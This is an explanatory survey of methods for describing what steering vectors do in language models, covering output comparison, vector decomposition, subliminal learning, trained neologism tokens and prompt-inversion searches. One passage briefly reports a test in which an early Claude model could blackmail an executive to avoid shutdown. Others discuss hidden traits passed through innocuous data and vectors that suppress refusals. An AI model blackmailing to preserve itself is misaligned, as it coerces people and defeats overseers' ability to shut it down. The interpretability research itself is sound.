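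| Pairs read | Expected steered answers with the trait | Expected unsteered answers with the trait | Chance of at least three steered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 40 | 6 | 2 | 95% |

A reader needs to read about 40 pairs together to have a good chance of noticing the trait. A batch of five contains two or more steered answers with the trait only 16% of the time.

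Confirming the difference takes more. With a perfect judge, the steered answer alone has the trait in 0.15 × 0.95 = 14.25% of pairs, the unsteered answer alone has it in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%, and the other 81.5% are ties. The score is

A(d) = 0.1425 + 0.815/2 = 0.55

even though the description is exactly right. A low score can therefore mean that the effect is rare, and someone who threw out every description below 0.6 would lose this one.

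The number of pairs needed to distinguish a rate p₁ from a lower rate p₀ is roughly

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where z₁ depends on how often one accepts a false alarm and z₂ on how often one wants to detect a real effect. With 5% false alarms (z₁ = 1.64) and an 80% chance of detection (z₂ = 0.84), n is about 108. If the describer has made 60 proposals, however, a 5% threshold would let through about three that are worthless. The 2023 follow-up by Zhong and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001, which makes z₁ 3.09 and n about 270. If steering had raised the trait to 50%, roughly ten pairs would have been enough at the looser threshold.

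These figures fit people's reported experience. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare sets of model outputs, participants said they needed anywhere from a handful to hundreds of outputs to judge a set.

### Splitting a vector before naming it

A vector can also be hard to describe because it does several things at once. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split such vectors into parts and named each part by comparing outputs. They used two difference-in-means vectors, one contrasting answers to biomedical questions with answers to general ones, and the other contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones. They built both for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at layers halfway and three-quarters of the way through, for a total of eight settings.

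An average can't be split without more information, so they went back to the individual activations. They paired each positive activation a⁺ with the most similar negative one a⁻ in the same batch and subtracted:

vᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − a⁻(nearest to aᵢ⁺)

Pairing similar activations should cancel what the particular word contributes and leave the difference in context. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 entries to rebuild these differences:

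vᵢ ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f₁₆w₁₆, with every f ≥ 0

On average, four of the weights f are above zero for each difference. Hiramatsu and colleagues call the directions w basis vectors but don't claim that they are linearly independent. If a teacher vector mixed patience with length, one would hope to find a basis vector for each.

To name a basis vector, they steered the model with it on 10 general instructions and gave GPT-5.4 the steered and unsteered answers. They used an intermediate strength, at which the added vector was as long as an average activation at the middle layer, or 0.8 times as long at the later one. The names then went through three filters:

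- Several judge models decided whether the name was relevant to the positive dataset.
- A judge scored 128 new steered answers from 0 to 2 for how well they fitted the name, and the average had to exceed 1.
- The judges saw all the remaining names together and voted for a set without overlaps. A basis vector needed more than half the votes.

Of the 128 basis vectors in the eight settings, 36 survived. The biomedical vector yielded names such as "Medical disease terminology" and "Frames the topic as a medical condition", and one basis vector mostly made the model use the word "patients". The vector meant to produce unsafe answers contained directions with the opposite effect, which made the model call a request illegal. Subtracting one of these directions from the whole vector made refusals less common at the middle layers, as expected from the names, but had little effect at the later layers.

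To measure how consistent each vector's effect was, a judge named the most prominent new concept in each answer to another 128 instructions. The table gives the average similarity between these concepts, with the number of surviving vectors in parentheses. For the control in the last column, Hiramatsu and colleagues skipped the autoencoder, picked 16 of the individual differences vᵢ at random, and named and filtered them in the same way.

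| Vector | Model and layer | Whole vector | Basis vectors | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen, middle | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Biomedical | Qwen, later | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) |
| Biomedical | Llama, middle | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) |
| Biomedical | Llama, later | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) |
| Unsafe | Qwen, middle | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) |
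| Unsafe | Qwen, later | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) |
| Unsafe | Llama, middle | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) |
| Unsafe | Llama, later | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none |

The basis vectors were more consistent than the whole vector in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, the whole vector happened to be almost entirely about cyberattacks. The control shows that part of the improvement comes from filtering, which keeps only vectors with a consistent effect. Even so, the autoencoder produced 36 usable directions, compared with 13 from random choice. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, gave similar consistency with different names.

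A vector can score low as a whole and still have a short description. For the biomedical vector, the judge's concepts included "mouse model", "immune response" and "neuroinflammation". These count as dissimilar, but "biomedical research" would cover all of them. The measure gives higher scores to vectors with narrow effects, even though a broad effect can be just as easy to describe.

The names also cover only part of each vector. Rebuilding a whole vector took 9 to 14 of the 16 basis vectors, but only 2 to 7 had a name that passed the filter. Hiramatsu and colleagues remark that some basis vectors may capture subtle changes of style or tone, or just noise. Their filter removes these along with duplicates and off-topic names. That suits someone who wants reliable controls, but the discarded vectors are more interesting to someone looking for effects that resist description. Using more basis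 vectors produced more names and finer ones. In one setting, 33 of 128 passed the filter, so some of what went unnamed with 16 was probably just too coarsely divided.

Language models did all the naming and scoring, and Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels for comparison. The judge also scored steered answers without seeing unsteered ones, so a name that fits the model's ordinary answers could pass. The naming step doesn't depend on examples of a target, so it would work just as well on vectors found by a search.

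### Describing damage, or missing the effect

Strong steering damages text, and the describer may report the damage. When the judge named concepts for a basis vector about cell signaling, its answers included "repetitive gibberish text" and "repetitive nonsense syllables". In a second run of the whole experiment, one of the names that passed every filter was "Fabricated factual details". This name could describe a real effect of the biomedical vector, or an effect that any disturbance that large would have on a model.

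Checking on held-out pairs doesn't help here, because if the steered answers are incoherent, the description "is incoherent" will score close to 1. Repeating the comparison with random vectors of the same length helps more, since any differences they also produce can be set aside. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature until it changed the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, so that no feature disturbed the model much more than another. This makes comparisons fairer, but the right amount still has to be found by trial and error.

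The questions may also fail to elicit the effect. For example, a vector might make a model keep its answer when a user wrongly insists that it made a mistake. Ten general instructions contain no such user, so the steered and unsteered answers would look alike. Even if one question in fifty provoked the behavior, ten random questions would miss it 82% of the time. The builder's own examples are the obvious source of better questions. The describer is unlikely to merely name their topic, because the steered and unsteered answers share it.

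Describers also tend to use familiar labels. Zhong and colleagues saw their fine-tuned GPT-3 repeat descriptions from its training data or describe a detail of a single text. They also tried replacing it with a system that could only choose from a fixed pool of 302 descriptions, which they had compiled with GPT-3's help. The system's choice was close to the human description for 10 of the 54 pairs, compared with 33 for the fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters. The fixed pool thus missed most differences, including many that a short phrase could express.

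An obvious difference can hide a subtler one in the same way. For the 2023 follow-up, the researchers created collections that differed completely in one respect, such as language, and partly in another, such as topic. Telling the system which respect mattered made it correct 12% more often. A researcher with an undescribed vector can't tell the system which difference matters, but can rule out differences it has already found. If the describer reports that steered answers are longer, the researcher can compare only answers of equal length and ask again. Otherwise, "gives more detail" may pass every check as a description of a patience vector, because patient answers usually give more detail.

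Zhong and colleagues also admit that a single short sentence may not capture all the differences between two collections, and that people can know more than they can put into words. In their results, though, most of the early failures disappeared when they used a better proposer and a verifier.

### A signal that no reader can see

This method is hardest to use when the outputs differ in ways nobody can detect by reading them. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training on another model's outputs that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which a "teacher" model told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers may then answer a question about its favorite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), rules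 and a GPT-4.1 judge first removed anything that referred to the trait, but the remaining data still passed it on in all eight of the new tasks tried. A describer would have a harder task than this judge, because it would not be told what to look for.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, produced the same effect with a steering vector. They trained each vector to make a model say a specific animal's name or a specific phrase, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They steered the model while it wrote lists of random three-digit numbers, and kept only the lists that contained nothing else. Anyone comparing these lists with unsteered ones would see numbers in both.

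To find out how much information about the vector the lists contained, the researchers froze the model and trained a new vector from scratch to make the steered lists more likely. In a DeepSeek model, the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original averaged about 0.75 for animals and 0.73 for phrases. Results varied a lot. In Qwen, the similarity was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" but only 0.16 for a phrase about the world ending. When they ran the procedure on unsteered lists, the similarity was near zero. So training on steered outputs can recover information about the vector that reading them can't, which is one reason to train a new token on them.

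Comparing outputs worked well once the researchers had the new vector. They steered the model at strengths from 0 to 10 on short neutral questions such as "Who are you?" and gave GPT-4o all the answers. They told it that the text would degrade as the strength rose, but not which strengths to trust. At a strength of 7, the vector for the Obama phrase made Qwen repeat the phrase. A judge scored how well GPT-4o's guesses matched the true target on a scale from 0 to 3. For the DeepSeek model, 15 of 17 scored above 2, which generally means that the guess identified the target.

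The effect of the same kind of vector was obvious in answers to small talk but could not be seen in lists of numbers. If a describer finds nothing, the questions are the first thing to change. Training a classifier to separate steered from unsteered answers, then testing it on new ones, would also help. If the classifier succeeded where every description scored about 0.5, that would show the vector changes the text in a way the describer missed.

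Even then, it may be possible to describe the difference in an unusual way. Morgulis and Hewitt cite a hypothesis by Zur and colleagues that making "owl" more probable also makes certain unrelated tokens more probable, including particular numbers. If so, a table of how often each number appears would describe the effect on the lists, though no reader would think to write one.

These conditions favored recovery. Morgulis and Hewitt knew how the steering worked, and their procedure failed in early trials when a prompt rather than a vector had given the teacher its trait. Every target was also a word or phrase that the vector could make the model say. They point out that steering vectors can encode many kinds of behavior, not all of which correspond to a neat phrase.

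## Teaching the model a new word for what the vector does

Training on a steered model's outputs can recover information that reading them misses, but Morgulis and Hewitt recovered another vector, which still needed a description. In neologism learning, a researcher instead adds a new word to the model's vocabulary, trains the word on examples of a behavior, and asks the model what the word means.

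### Training a single embedding

A language model looks up each token in a table of embeddings, the vectors that enter the residual stream before the first layer. Hewitt and colleagues add one entry to this table, start it as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, and train only this new embedding. They append a request such as "Give me a {neologism} answer" to ordinary questions, where {neologism} is the new token. Each question has a chosen response, which shows the behavior, and a rejected one, which is what the model would normally write. For most of their experiments, a stronger model wrote three chosen responses to each of 700 questions.

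Training adjusts only the new embedding e. The simplest objective is to make the chosen response y_c likely after the prompt x:

minimize over e: −log p_e(y_c | x), averaged over the examples

Another loss, which also uses the rejected response y_r, generally worked better. Let p₀ be the model with the embedding at its starting value. The gain of a response y is

g(y) = β log [p_e(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

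where β is a constant, and the loss for one example is

L = −log σ(g(y_c) − g(y_r)) − log σ(g(y_c))

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). (The paper prints one sign in the first term differently. This is the standard form of the preference loss on which it builds.) The first term falls when the chosen response gains more than the rejected one, and the second falls when the chosen response gains at all. Both gains start at 0, which gives a loss of 1.39. If the chosen response gains 2 and the rejected one loses 1, the loss drops to 0.18. If they lose 1 and 4 instead, the difference between them is the same, but the loss is 1.36, because the embedding has made the desired answer less likely too.

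Across seven behaviors, including brevity, flattery and refusal, the tokens closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the chosen ones. The simpler objective closed 70%. On five of the behaviors, Hewitt and colleagues also tried putting ten examples in the prompt, which closed 46% of the gap, while the trained tokens closed 101%. A token can therefore convey a behavior that the model doesn't pick up from a handful of examples.

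Hewitt and colleagues point out in their position paper that, because nothing else changes, the model's output stays the same whenever the new word is absent. The model that explains the word is therefore the original one.

The token may not behave like an ordinary word, though. When Hewitt and colleagues rephrased the request, for example by asking for an answer "in a {neologism} manner", the average for the five behaviors fell to 75%. Training on ten phrasings and six negated ones ("not a {neologism} answer") raised it to 96%. The embeddings could also grow unusually long, and penalizing lengths above 1 raised the average to 105%. A question about the word's meaning is also an unfamiliar kind of sentence, so a bad explanation may only mean that the training sentences weren't varied enough.

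### Asking what the word means

The quickest way to get a description is to ask for a list of synonyms. Hewitt and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire for behaviors that don't fit in one word. It has four basic questions and provides the opening words of each answer.

| Request | Opening words of the answer |
|---|---|
| Give five synonyms for the word | "Okay, here's a list of 5 synonyms" |
| Describe what such responses are | Such responses "are characterized by" |
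| Describe the sentiment of the coming response | "I'll use a very {neologism} tone that" |
| Give an instruction that would cause the behavior | "Here's an instruction that would cause my behavior" |

They ask each question in three versions, for twelve in total: by itself, with a note that they are trying to understand the model's behavior, and with a note that they are trying to understand it as a language model. Each ends with the request used in training, "Give me a {neologism} answer", so that the token appears in a familiar context. They also ask Gemma nearly the same questions without the token, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condenses the two sets of answers into one instruction.

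The opening words make the model answer without telling it which words to choose. Without them, it may not treat the token as a familiar word. When the researchers once asked for synonyms without an opening, Gemma answered that the token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". (Its list of synonyms included "lack", the odd synonym for brevity.) The openings are not completely neutral. "A very {neologism} tone" implies that the behavior is a tone, which fits flattery better than answering in one sentence.

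The answers vary a lot in quality, and Gemma can learn a behavior well but describe it badly. One token made Gemma give factually wrong answers, slightly more reliably than the training examples did. When asked about it, Gemma described misspellings, truncated sentences and "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". In two of the three answers about sentiment, Gemma promised to be friendly and helpful, and one suggested instruction was to pose as a philosophical chatbot named Zenith. Gemini's summary was an instruction to produce random words or strings of characters, with no mention of false facts.

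An answer can also display the behavior instead of describing it. Gemma used "like" constantly when it answered questions about the token for overusing "like". Gemini's summary recommended the word as a filler, but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred this from the style of the answers. If so, the questionnaire worked as a comparison of outputs, with Gemini rather than Gemma describing the behavior.

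The starting word is another source of error. The researchers chose "single" and "accurate" because they were unrelated to the behaviors, but some of the synonyms look suspiciously close to those starting words.

| Behavior in training | Starting word | Some of Gemma's synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Overusing "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, unique |
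| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, identical |
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy |

"Solitary" is a synonym for "single" and has nothing to do with saying "like". Only the last row shows no trace of the starting word. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) gives a reason to expect such traces. It starts each token from the average embedding of the words in an instruction, and the trained token for answering in French is still closer to "French" than to any other word. The paper attributes this to the starting point. Someone who doesn't know what a vector does should therefore train the token several times, starting from unrelated words, and trust only the descriptions that recur.

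### Using a steered model's answers as the examples

To apply the method to a steering vector, the researcher uses steered answers as the chosen responses and unsteered answers to the same questions as the rejected ones. The researcher switches the vector off while training the token and questioning the model, so it can't distort the description. The method doesn't require anyone to know what the behavior is. *Concept Tokens* (2026) also trains a single embedding, but it uses a collection of definitions, which aren't available here.

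The vector goes into a middle layer and usually acts at every position of the answer, while the token enters once, at the input, and every layer processes it. Training adjusts the token's embedding to make the steered answers more likely than the normal ones, and the resulting embedding needn't correspond to anything in the vector.

### An "evil" vector that the model described as dread

In 2026, a researcher tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The experiment used difference-in-means vectors for three traits (evil, sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate), following an existing method for making "persona vectors". In that method, the model answers questions under instructions that either encourage or discourage the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 20 questions with five phrasings of the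 instruction. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a judge model then discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait or its absence.

The evil vector seemed to work. A judge gave the steered answers an average score of 92.89 out of 100 for evil. When the researcher asked the steered model to describe itself, its answers were somewhat incoherent but fitted an evil character.

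The researcher then trained one token on the original evil answers, which came from prompting, and another on answers that Qwen gave under the vector. Qwen described the first token as ordinary evil and the second mainly as a kind of masochistic existential dread, with a little evil mixed in. The judge model produced this summary from Qwen's answers to many differently worded questions. The researcher supplied the openings of those answers because Qwen otherwise often treated the token as a typo.

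A second measurement used the vector itself. An unsteered copy of Qwen read each answer, and the researcher projected the resulting activation a onto the vector v:

projection = a·v / ‖v‖

Texts with a larger projection push the model's state further in the vector's direction. Both the prompted evil answers and the steered answers projected much further than normal ones. Answers that Qwen wrote when asked to use the dread token projected furthest, more than two standard deviations beyond the steered answers, yet the judge scored them lower for evil, at 80.21.

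To separate dread from evil, the researcher wrote a detailed prompt asking for answers that were full of dread but not evil. Qwen told someone who wanted power that the pursuit of it was "a grim mirage" in "the eternal shadow of existence". Such answers projected onto the vector about as strongly as steered ones but scored only 18.71 for evil. The researcher concluded that the vector was better explained as a dread vector, which produces evil when the model expresses the dread freely.

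### Warmth and mysticism

The result for the sycophancy vector was similar but milder. Qwen described its token mainly as warmth, and when asked for synonyms it gave "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels", which suggest infatuation. It described the hallucination token as mysticism.

| Answers | Score for the intended trait | Projection on the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Steered toward evil | 92.89 | High |
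| Dread token | 80.21 | Higher than steered |
| "Dreadful but not evil" prompt | 18.71 | About as high as steered |
| Steered toward sycophancy | 89.13 | High |
| "Warm but not sycophantic" prompt | 55.37 | High |

A score of 55.37 is still more than half the scale. Either Qwen couldn't be warm without some sycophancy, or the judge couldn't tell them apart. A commenter on the post argued that warmth and sycophancy were always close, since much of what people call sycophancy in chatbots is a wish to please and avoid conflict. On that view, "warmth" describes the vector fairly and doesn't show that it missed its target.

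For the hallucination vector, mystical answers again had a high projection, but their trait score did not fall much. In one answer, Qwen wrote that John F. Kennedy never met aliens and then invited the user to imagine that he had. The judge counted such answers as hallucinations although the model had just corrected the error, a judgment the researcher calls debatable. This case therefore provides little evidence about whether the vector encodes mysticism instead of false claims.

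### Whether "dread" is the right description

The strong projection of non-evil answers shows that a text can score high on the evil vector without being evil, but it doesn't show that the vector contains no evil. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first for evil and the second for dread, and the vector is (2, 3). A text at (0, 5) contains only dread and has a projection of 15/√13, or about 4.2. A steered text at (2, 3) contains both traits but has a projection of only 3.6. The projection alone can't distinguish a text that matches the whole vector from one that strongly matches part of it. Another commenter similarly objected that convincing results in one dimension leave open what the data look like in the others.

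A better comparison uses the opposite prompt, which asks for answers that are evil but not dreadful. In the toy example, an all-evil text at (5, 0) would have a projection of 2.8, but its projection onto a vector of pure dread, (0, 3), would be zero. When the researcher tried this prompt, the answers were only slightly less separated from normal answers than the dreadful ones were. The post treats this as mild evidence for dread. But if the vector encoded only dread, these answers should have been close to normal, unless they were gloomy despite the instruction. The result fits a vector containing similar amounts of both traits better than it fits a dread vector.

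The comparison between these two prompts is fair because each is a single detailed prompt. The comparison with the original evil answers is less fair because those answers came from five vaguer prompts and were probably more varied. The researcher measured separation by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a pooled standard deviation. If two groups' averages differ by 4 and each group has a standard deviation of 2, d is 2. If a detailed prompt makes one group more uniform and lowers its standard deviation to 1, d rises to about 2.5 even though the averages haven't changed. For this reason, the researcher warns against reading much into the exact ranking.

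Another trait, such as a theatrical style, could also explain the projections of both sets of answers, because the examples behind the vector contrast evil characters with an ordinary assistant, and subtraction keeps everything that differs between them. One commenter thought the evil answers sounded more like a drama student playing a villain than like real evil. A study by Anthropic and others, reported by the AI news site The Decoder, makes this plausible. It examined how firmly three open models, including one from the Qwen family, keep to the assistant role. When the researchers pushed the models' activations away from the direction associated with that role, some began to speak in a mystical, theatrical way. Dread and mysticism could both be names for that style, but warmth fits this explanation less well. A simple check would be to project cheerful but theatrical answers onto the evil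 vector. A high projection would point to theatricality instead of dread.

The main evidence that dread *causes* the evil is the dread token, which produced evil answers even when the prompt didn't mention evil. But this token was trained on answers that scored 92.89 for evil, so it could have encoded the evil directly. Calling its effect "dread" assumes that Qwen described it accurately, which is the point in question. Gemma's account of the wrong-answer token shows that a description can miss what a token does. However, the same method did identify evil when the training answers came from prompts, which supports Qwen's description.

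A negative emotion may lead to harmful behavior. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a test in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Amplifying a "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and amplifying a "calm" one made it less common. This shows a causal link in another model, but the Qwen vector may not work the same way.

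Even if Qwen described the token correctly, the token may mean something that the vector doesn't contain. Answers produced with the token projected further than the steered answers used to train it, so training did more than copy them. The researcher suggests that training on steered answers lets the token capture what the vector "really gets at", perhaps from subtle patterns in how the vector interacts with the model. But the contrast between chosen and rejected answers may instead have trained the embedding to exaggerate any difference between them, including side effects of steering. If the steered answers were vague and rambling, Qwen might have used "dread" as the nearest word for that quality.

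In the post's controls, neither the steered answers nor the token's training was enough by itself to explain the token's unusual strength. A new steering vector built from the steered answers produced about as much evil as the old one, with much less coherence and no higher projection. The token trained on prompted answers showed neither the high projection nor the dread. Across several random seeds, traits and steering strengths, the tokens trained on steered answers consistently projected further than the steered answers did. That makes a measurement fluke unlikely in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but all the results come from this one model, and a stable projection doesn't guarantee that every such token would be described as dread.

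Steering with the separate parts would be more informative than measuring more projections. A researcher could build a vector d from the dreadful but non-evil answers and remove its direction from the original:

v′ = v − (v·d / ‖d‖²) d

If v′ still made Qwen evil, the evil couldn't depend on dread alone. If v′ had little effect and d by itself produced evil answers to ordinary questions, the researcher's explanation would be much more plausible. The researcher would need to match the vectors' strengths, since removing part of a vector also shortens it. This would test whether "dread" describes the vector's effect, which is all that a description has to do here. It would not establish what the vector represents inside the model, because *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioral output alone can't settle such questions.

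## Converting a vector back into a text instruction

A new token reproduces a vector's effect, but someone still has to describe the token. A researcher can instead search directly for a text that reproduces the vector's effect when placed in the unsteered model's prompt. This is an optimization problem that requires a measure of how well a text replaces the vector and a way to find better texts.

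### What the text should match

Let x be a question, s the candidate text, and y an answer that the steered model gave to x. The researcher can compare the steered model with the prompted one through their activations, their next-token probabilities or the steered answers:

- **Activations:** minimize over s: Σ ‖a(x, s) − t(x)‖², summed over chosen layers and positions
- **Probabilities:** minimize over s: Σᵢ KL( p_v(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, s, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )
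- **Answers:** minimize over s: −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, s, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Here t is the steered activation, a is the unsteered activation with s in the prompt, p_v and p are the steered and unsteered models' probabilities, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Adding s to the prompt shifts the positions of the tokens after it, so the activation objective can compare activations only at tokens that both runs share, such as the formatting tokens that a chat model puts between the question and the answer.

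The second and third objectives favor the same text if the researcher samples enough steered answers. Suppose the steered model begins an answer with "Let's" 80% of the time and "The" 20% of the time. A text that reproduces these probabilities has a KL of 0 and an average loss of 0.50 on sampled answers. A text that makes the two words equally likely has a KL of 0.19 and an average loss of 0.69, so the losses differ by the same amount as the KLs. The second objective uses the full probabilities, which reduces the noise from sampling, but the third works even if the researcher has kept only the steered model's text.

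The activation objective needs no sampled answers and provides thousands of numbers to match, which helps when searching for a text. But a text that produced the same answers through quite different activations would score poorly on it.

### Searching token by token

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, improves a text by changing one token at a time. It starts from filler, such as a row of x's, and computes how the loss would respond to small changes in each token's embedding. This gives a cheap estimate of the effect of a swap:

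change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · gradient

If the current embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1), switching to a token at (0, 1) should lower the loss by 3, and switching to one at (1, 1) should lower it by 1. These estimates are rough because the loss isn't linear, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist of tokens for each position. It then measures the actual loss for several hundred random swaps from the shortlists, keeps the text with the lowest loss and repeats.

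Few researchers have used such a search to invert steering vectors. The most direct attempt is Akar's (2026) bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*. Akar combined GCG with the activation objective to find 20 tokens that could follow a question and replace a vector. The main test used difference-in-means vectors for answering in German, built from German and English versions of the same material. The target activations were those at the formatting tokens before the answer, with the vector added there at four layers.

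The table shows how often the unsteered models answered in German when given the text the search found. For the second column, the search found a separate text for each of 30 questions. For the others, it found a single text for 20 training questions, and Akar then tried that text on 30 new questions.

| Model | Separate texts | One text, training questions | One text, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
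| Gemma 2 2B | 86.7% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96.7% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 95.0% | 96.7% |

A single text that works on new questions comes closer to describing the vector than a separate text for each question, which is hardly a description at all. Gemma's scores are also near their ceiling, because adding the vector itself at the formatting tokens produced German only 90% of the time. Akar then turned Gemma's 30 texts back into a steering vector by averaging the activation changes they had caused. At a strength of 2, this new vector produced German 80% of the time.

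Matching only the angle between the activations and the vector, as the earlier method Steering-SSR does, gave at most 53.3% for Gemma. Searching for a text that made the model likely to produce a fixed German opening sentence gave 36.7%. This search resembles the third objective but uses one handwritten sentence instead of real steered answers, so its result doesn't show that activations are the better target.

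The match was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusals, and the thesis tested no other behaviors. Even with German, the search did badly when Akar halved the vector's strength, and the texts for Gemma produced German on only 53.3% of questions. Answering in German is easy to put into words, so this failure doesn't show that the behavior is hard to describe.

### Rounding to the nearest words

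Another approach uses ordinary gradient descent to optimize 20 vectors in the embedding space that need not match real tokens, then replaces each with the closest real token. At the lower strength, these free vectors made Gemma answer in German 96.7% of the time, so the activation target was good enough and the restriction to real tokens had limited the other search. But when Akar replaced the free vectors with their nearest tokens, the resulting text produced no German. PEZ, a related method, is designed to limit this loss by rounding to real tokens at every step and computing the gradient at the rounded text.

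Rounding can also give a perfectly readable text that has nothing to do with what the free vectors do. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, produced such cases deliberately. They trained free vectors as prompts for GPT-2 on five text-classification tasks, with a penalty for moving away from a text they had chosen beforehand:

minimize over p: task loss(p) + γ · distance(p, embeddings of the chosen text)

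The 62 chosen texts, including a line of computer code, were random passages or instructions for other tasks. On four of the five tasks, the trained prompts rounded to nearly the chosen text (an average word overlap of at least 94%) and lost no more than about 2% of their accuracy. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy even though its nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts that rounded to a correct description of the task did no better than prompts that rounded to irrelevant text.

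This is possible because many different vectors round to the same token. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), and each free vector rounds to the token whose embedding has the larger dot product with it. Then (0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, −5) both round to "cat", although they are very different inputs to the network. A deep network can greatly amplify such differences, and the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

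Rewarding fluency doesn't solve the problem if the search rewards it in the wrong place. Khashabi and colleagues consider an objective that multiplies usefulness by readability:

maximize over p: P(data | p) × P(rounded p)

The first factor depends on the free vectors, and the second depends on the rounded text. Both can be high even when the text describes a different or contradictory task.

### Keeping the text readable

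A better objective applies both tests to the text itself:

minimize over s: L(s) − μ · (1/|s|) log p_LM(s)

L is any of the losses above, |s| is the number of tokens, p_LM is the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and μ sets the importance of fluency. Suppose a string of gibberish has a loss of 0.10 and an average negative log-probability of 9 per token, while a normal sentence has a loss of 0.15 and an average of 3. With μ = 0.02, the totals are 0.28 for the gibberish and 0.21 for the sentence, so the sentence has the lower total. With μ = 0.005, they are 0.145 and 0.165, so the gibberish does. There is no correct μ, so a researcher should try several.

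Without a fluency term, nothing keeps the search near ordinary language. Akar got no higher success rates by starting from "Please answer in German" instead of x's, because the search optimizes tokens regardless of whether they form a sentence. An unreadable text that works on one model may not work on another. The single text for Gemma 2 2B produced German in only 5% of answers from Gemma 2 9B.

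Akar partly solved this by stopping the search halfway, having another language model rewrite the text as fluent prose, and then resuming. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the text for Gemma 2 2B worked on 96.7% of new questions, up from 73.3%. It also worked on all of them in Gemma 2 9B. But the final distance from the target activations was about the same as without rewriting, so this distance is a poor guide to how well a text works.

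The search resumes after the rewrite, so its final text may be unreadable again. Rewriting only at the end avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. For Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5.5's rewrite produced German on 70% of questions, while Llama 3.1 8B's rewrite produced it on none.

A language model can also run the whole search. Like the describer that compares outputs, it reads steered and unsteered answers, but it proposes instructions and then revises the best ones based on the cases where they did worst. The proposals are readable from the start, and one revision can change "explain slowly" to "check that the learner has followed before moving on", which no single-token swap could do. However, the search covers only instructions that the model proposes.

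This kind of search also has a loophole, because a prompt can reproduce an answer by quoting it. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) searched for prompts that reproduce steered answers using GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt. The resulting prompts typically quoted part of the steered answer and told the model to repeat it. A length limit, a ban on quoting and a final check on unseen questions would exclude most of these prompts.

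### States that no prompt produces

Mishra and colleagues ask whether any prompt can produce the activations that steering produces. They treat this as a question of whether the function from prompts to activations is surjective, meaning that every point in its target space comes from some input. Their main result is that a search for a prompt that exactly matches the steered activations will almost surely fail, however good the search is.

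Each prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so prompts are countable, meaning they could be listed one after another. The residual stream's possible values, however, form a continuous space. The states that prompts produce are therefore isolated points in that space, and a random shift from one of them will land in a gap between them with probability 1.

Unlike a random vector, a difference-in-means steering vector is computed from the same model's responses to prompts, so adding it might conceivably move the model from one prompt's state to another's. For example, if every state were a whole number, adding the difference between two states to a third would always give another whole number.

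To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the model's weights Θ as the variable. For two prompts, they measure the gap between an ordinary state r′ and a steered state r + v:

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

With common activation functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They therefore need only find one setting of the weights for which g is positive, and they construct one for each kind of case. The argument extends a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state, even after training.

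They prove three theorems:

- A random steering vector almost surely takes the model to a state that no prompt produces.
- The same is true of a difference-in-means vector built from at least two prompts of each kind.
- Someone can choose a vector that makes a steered state equal a prompt's state at one token, but the two will almost surely differ at the next.

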